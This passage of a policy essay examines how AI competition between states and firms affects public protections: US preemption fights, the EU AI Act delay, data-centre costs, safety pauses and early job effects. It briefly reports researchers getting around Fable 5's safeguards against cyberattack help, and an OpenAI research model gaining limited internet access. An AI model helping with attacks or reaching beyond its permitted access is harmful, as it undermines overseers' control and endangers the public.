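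A government also has to want to spend the money on its people. Equatorial Guinea had enough oil income to save many more children than it did. Abundance makes it cheaper for a government to help people, which will benefit them a great deal if the government is mildly well disposed to them, but very little otherwise.

### Dependants, voters and owners

States already support millions of people who do no paid work. Children may repay the cost as adults, but 85-year-old pensioners and severely disabled people usually won't. Yet rich countries spend more on pensions than on schools. This is good evidence that governments don't treat people purely as investments.

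How states treat people who don't work today is weaker evidence about a country in which hardly anyone works. Pensioners vote, their children pay taxes, and most workers expect to grow old themselves. People who can't work are a minority, and they have relatives and friends whom the state needs. If nobody's labour mattered, people would still care about one another, but dependants would no longer have relatives or friends with economic power.

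Votes and laws could keep protecting people after the conditions that produced them disappear. For example, social spending kept growing after mass armies shrank. Von Knebel is less hopeful, citing a study in which only about a fifth of democracies that began to slide towards autocracy avoided breaking down. That figure doesn't apply to healthy democracies, but it suggests that institutions may not last long once leaders start to dismantle them.

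The samurai's legal rights outlasted their usefulness, but only briefly. Carvalho mentions them because Japan's finest swordsmen were no match for conscripts with rifles. In the early 1870s, the new government was still spending about a third of its revenue on hereditary stipends for the samurai while trying to build an army and industry that could stand up to foreign powers. In 1876 it replaced the stipends with bonds, which gave many samurai a much smaller income. The conscript army helped defeat a samurai rebellion the next year. Samurai could find other work as officials, teachers and policemen, but people replaced by advanced AI might not have such alternatives.

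Owning property could protect people better than a stipend. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes Kulveit's economic argument on the grounds that people who lost their wages would still own capital, which would produce large incomes in an automated economy. If AI systems owned nothing, all income would go to people. AI could also invest on their behalf, so they wouldn't need to understand the new economy to benefit from it.

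This objection is strong for humanity as a whole but weak for most individuals. In the United States, the richest tenth of households own close to nine-tenths of all shares, and the essay itself says that only a small fraction of people would hold this capital. Owners also depend on the state to enforce their claims. British aristocrats lost most of their political power over the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, but many stayed rich because the law still protected their property, whereas Russian aristocrats lost almost everything within a few years of 1917.

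### Reducing the pressure

A state with no serious rival would have little reason to cut spending on its people for the sake of power, so how it treated them would depend mainly on who governed it. But the chance of reaching that position could make the contest harsher beforehand. In the contest model, each side spends a quarter of the prize's value, so both spend more when the prize is larger, as it would be if the winner could dominate everyone else.

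A treaty could reduce the competitive pressure without any one competitor having to win. States might agree to spend a minimum share of their AI income on their people, just as they agreed on a minimum tax for multinational companies. Such a treaty would be difficult to achieve. The United States was powerful enough to obtain an exemption from the minimum tax, and a treaty on AI income would need the countries that lead in AI to join, even though they would have the most to give up.

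Some taxes are less exposed to competition between states. Irwin and colleagues propose a "token tax", a charge on AI use. Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models process, and companies already bill customers for them. A 10 per cent tax would raise 10 cents from each $1 of use. The money would go to the country where people used the AI, so a company couldn't avoid the tax by moving its computers abroad. But the government could lose revenue when people ran AI on their own machines, a problem that Irwin and colleagues leave for further research.

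The token tax would not fix the problem in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model. Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment, so a firm that replaced staff with AI would pay nothing extra. The tax could pay for schools and pensions, but it wouldn't slow the layoffs. A charge on firms' own use of AI could slow them, though it would again give firms a reason to move work abroad.

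Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass such taxes before they lose their reasons to care about citizens. A treaty should also come before then. Workers can still strike, soldiers can still refuse orders, and governments still need income tax, so people who want protection have more bargaining power now than they would after automation.

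## What has been traded away or protected in the AI race so far

The policies of 2025 and 2026 show how governments and companies behave when they believe, or say, that they are in a race. Politicians in Washington and Brussels cited foreign competition while trying to loosen rules on AI. But the US government also held back some of the most capable American models, and OpenAI paused some of its own training. These policies can't show how a government would treat people it no longer needs, because states and firms still need most people's work.

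### The attempt to override state AI laws

Congress has passed no general law on AI, so the states have written their own. Thirty-eight of them adopted about 100 AI measures in 2025, according to ASIS International's *Trump Signs AI EO*. The Trump administration and many technology companies want a federal law that would override such measures. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the first attempt, a ten-year ban on enforcing the state measures (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*, 2026). The Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) credits much of that defeat to Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator.

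President Trump then acted without Congress. His December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), describes the United States as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy". In it, he told the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold broadband money from states whose laws his administration considered onerous. He had already warned that without a single federal standard "China will easily catch us" (quoted by ASIS International).

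A year later, no federal law overrides state AI laws. The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026, but other parts of the order had stalled by May, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. State legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, the Associated Press reported in June in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*. That month two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a draft bill that would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build AI. In return, the largest developers would have had to publish safety plans and hire auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*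 that the draft would have displaced safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's revised bill of November would let stronger state laws stand.

Colorado is the clearest case of a state weakening its own AI protections. Its 2024 law required companies to guard against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. In May 2026 the governor signed a weaker replacement that relies mainly on notices. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC as saying this removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The article also mentions lawsuits by Elon Musk's company xAI and by the Justice Department, although the Associated Press reported in June that it had seen no sign of the administration challenging a state's AI law in court. Federal pressure may have contributed to the change, but governors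 in several states had already blocked broad AI laws because they thought them too hard on the industry. The original Colorado law never took effect, so nobody can measure how many people lost a job or a loan because they lacked its protection.

Competition with China looks more like a pretext for the order than its cause. The order complains that fifty sets of rules are costly to follow, that some laws push "ideological bias" into AI, and that states are regulating beyond their borders. All three complaints would apply even if China had no AI companies. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes an industry representative making the case for preemption in December 2026 almost entirely on the cost of complying with different state laws. Colorado's rules on hiring would also have covered an employer using a Chinese model, so they gave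 Chinese developers no advantage there. Three days before signing the order, Trump said that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to approved customers in China. Officials argued that this would keep Chinese firms dependent on American technology, but it was a large concession to the rival whose competition supposedly justified opposing Colorado's law.

The argument applies better to rules on how developers build models, since these could slow American laboratories without affecting Chinese ones. But so far, state laws of this kind mostly require developers to write and follow safety plans, and American companies kept their lead while states passed these laws.

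### Europe's delayed rules

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run power grids. Developers of these systems have to check their data, keep records and make sure a person can oversee the system. Most of these requirements were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts.

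In September 2025 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, asked the EU to pause this stage. He said competitors in the United States and China were "far less constrained" (Draghi, 2025, *Mario Draghi in Brussels*), though he was complaining about slow decision-making in general, not only about AI rules. Two months later the European Commission proposed a delay as part of a programme to make Europe more competitive. It estimated that its changes would save €297 million to €433 million. It did no impact assessment, arguing that the changes were technical and did not reduce protection.

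The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect in July 2026. It postpones the main high-risk duties by sixteen months, to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to August 2028. Its stated reasons are the late arrival of technical standards and the slowness of national governments in appointing authorities to enforce the rules, with no mention of any rival power.

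Parliament and the member states also resisted some of the loosening. The Commission had wanted to drop a duty to register certain systems that developers consider exempt from the high-risk rules, but the final law keeps a simpler version of it. The law also bans AI that produces images of child abuse or sexual images of real people without their consent.

A job applicant rejected by a faulty hiring system in 2027 will have less protection than under the original timetable, despite the Commission's assurances. Older laws on discrimination and personal data still apply, which limits the loss. No one has measured the harm, and it would be hard to do so yet because the delay is only a few months old.

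The delay is unlikely to make Europe much stronger. Draghi said that the United States had produced 40 large AI models in the previous year, China 15 and the EU three. The high-risk duties were not in force then, so they could have contributed to that gap only by deterring investors in advance. He also cited natural gas prices nearly four times those in America, and privacy law that had raised the cost of data by about a fifth. The Commission's highest estimate of savings is less than 0.04 per cent of the €1,200 billion that Draghi says Europe needs to invest each year.

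Still, Europe would have had a reason for some delay even without foreign competition, because companies can't easily follow standards that nobody has finished writing. "Pretext" is therefore too strong a word for its decision. Fear of falling behind probably made politicians more willing to grant a delay and to make it longer.

### Data centres and long hours

In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centres, partly by exempting more of them from a full environmental review. The order accompanied a plan called *Winning the Race*. Local authorities kept their power over where data centres go, and the White House told Congress not to interfere with it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026).

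Of the cases in this section, only data centres have a measured cost to the public. The independent monitor of PJM, the power market for all or part of thirteen eastern and midwestern states, estimated that existing and expected data centres added $9.3 billion to one year's bill for keeping enough power stations available. That is about $140 for each of the region's 67 million people, though businesses pay part of it. The increase came mainly from demand that was already growing, not from the faster permits. In Memphis, xAI was rushing more to catch up with OpenAI than to compete with China, and it ran gas turbines for a data centre before it had air permits for them. The turbines were close to neighbourhoods that already had bad air, and residents and the city disagreed about how much worse the air became.

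The administration now asks for a gentler policy, which shows that one was available. In March 2026, seven technology companies pledged to pay for the power plants and grid connections their data centres need, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The pledge is voluntary and no federal law enforces it, but if the companies can afford to keep it, the race never required households to pay. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite an exit poll from November's elections in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

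Rivalry between firms has also led some managers to ask for longer working weeks. In February 2025 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin wrote privately to staff working on its AI models that 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot" for productivity, and that the final race to artificial general intelligence had begun. A private message is better evidence of motive than a speech would be. The World Health Organization and the International Labour Organization have linked weeks of 55 hours or more to a 35 per cent higher risk of stroke, but there are no good public figures on hours or illness at AI companies. Their engineers are also well paid and can usually find another job.

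### Holding back in the middle of a race

Contrary to what the race argument would suggest, the US government restricted access to two models from Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, in June 2026. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, and researchers reportedly found a way around the safeguards meant to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off all foreigners from Fable 5 and a restricted version, Mythos 5. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic had as little as ninety minutes to comply. The company couldn't check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 came back nineteen days later.

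Two weeks after the shutdown, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, then waited until July for permission to release the model widely. An order that Trump had signed on 2 June called for voluntary reviews and ruled out compulsory licensing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice, because every company remembers what happened to Anthropic. Conner (2026) followed this in October with *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* in Lawfare, noting that the government had still not published the framework.

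This episode suggests that rivalry doesn't always strip protections away, but the government may not have acted for the public's sake. A model that helps attackers break into computers threatens the state as well as its citizens, so a government that cared only about power might have done the same. The Pentagon was also in a legal fight with Anthropic at the time. Because the criteria are secret, outsiders can't tell whether a decision was made for safety or political reasons.

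America's position seems to have suffered little. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such controls could hand Chinese rivals a victory, and Chinese developers did keep releasing models throughout. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that one of them, Kimi K3, took first place on a major coding leaderboard in July. But government testers had put other leading Chinese models about six to eight months behind the best American ones, so the United States could lose nineteen days and keep most of its lead.

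Companies also held back work over safety concerns. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research model gained limited access to the internet, as the company explained that November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It had announced a shorter list of paused work in August. Reuters reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October, because it fell short in safety tests. A successor came out in November and ranked second among public models. OpenAI therefore had more room to delay than talk of a race suggests, although a smaller company with less money might not have survived the same choice.

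The heads of rival companies have even asked for a slower race. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did so in an essay on 12 September, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Trump replied by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could ruin them. Twenty-six Staffordshire potteries came close to doing so in 1863 because, like the AI companies, none of them could afford to go first. The AI companies may also have selfish motives. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* points out that the compulsory testing OpenAI wants would favour large firms and could shut cheap Chinese models out of the American market.

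The companies got a one-page agreement, which six of them signed at the White House on 29 September. They promised internal controls, outside audits and reviews by their boards (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026)). Trump called the agreement "morally binding" (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). The companies have since agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have board committees review their compliance by the end of January (Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). An agreement like this helps only if each company believes the others will keep it, and this one contains no penalty for breaking it.

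### Jobs so far

The evidence that AI is reducing employment is mixed, and most of it concerns young people. An August 2026 paper by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, reported that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The Banque de France found in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no visible fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring much. Young Canadians were also getting fewer jobs in work that AI hardly affects, which suggests that something else was reducing hiring. Other possible causes include the steep rise in interest rates in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, and the end of a hiring boom at technology companies.

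Even if AI caused the whole decline, rivalry might not have contributed to it. A company with no competitors would still replace a junior programmer with something cheaper. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, competition adds to such losses. But the three findings compare occupations or age groups, so they can't separate that extra loss from the effect of the technology itself. Rivalry between states is an even weaker explanation. Hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI also fell in France, where AI rules are stricter and the government has no realistic hope of leading the race.

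### What common rules would have to bind

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals on advanced AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and could limit how fast AI capabilities grow, but most of it would take effect only after eighteen months. None has passed. Democrats take control of both houses in January, though Trump could veto a bill.

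Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced on 30 November that the country would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement on human control of AI. The "Manchester Compact", still only a proposal, would include disclosure of risks and independent checks.

| Remedy | Whom it has to bind | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|
| American safety law | Every developer whose models Americans use | Downloading a foreign model |
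| International safety rules | At least the United States and China | Secret training |
| Tax on automated jobs | Countries competing for the same employers | Moving the work abroad |
| Tax on AI use | Everyone who sells AI services in a country | Running a model on one's own machines |

An American law would be useful because it would bind the companies that lead the race, but it would be less effective against open models, which anyone can download and run. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the current American framework does not cover these models, and that the most popular ones are Chinese. A regulator could stop American companies from offering such a model as a service, but it could not recall copies that people already have.

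Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House task force on AI, objects that if America slows down, its adversaries won't. Whether that matters depends on how long the slowdown lasts. If American developers are six months ahead and cut their pace by a quarter while Chinese developers keep theirs, the lead would last two years. In practice it might last longer, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and would have less to copy. So the United States can pause and test thoroughly on its own without losing its lead, but it would need China's agreement to slow down permanently. The two governments would also need a way to check on each other. Unlike a nuclear test in the atmosphere, training an AI model leaves no trace abroad, so inspectors might have to visit data centres or track the chips inside them.

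Taxes on automation depend less on China's agreement. But if only one country taxed automated jobs, its exporters would face cheaper rivals abroad, even with a matching tax on imports. The token tax on AI use avoids that problem but would not slow layoffs. Neither tax is in the three bills as Hashim and colleagues describe them. Those bills concern dangerous models and would not stop a company from replacing its entire staff with a safe model.
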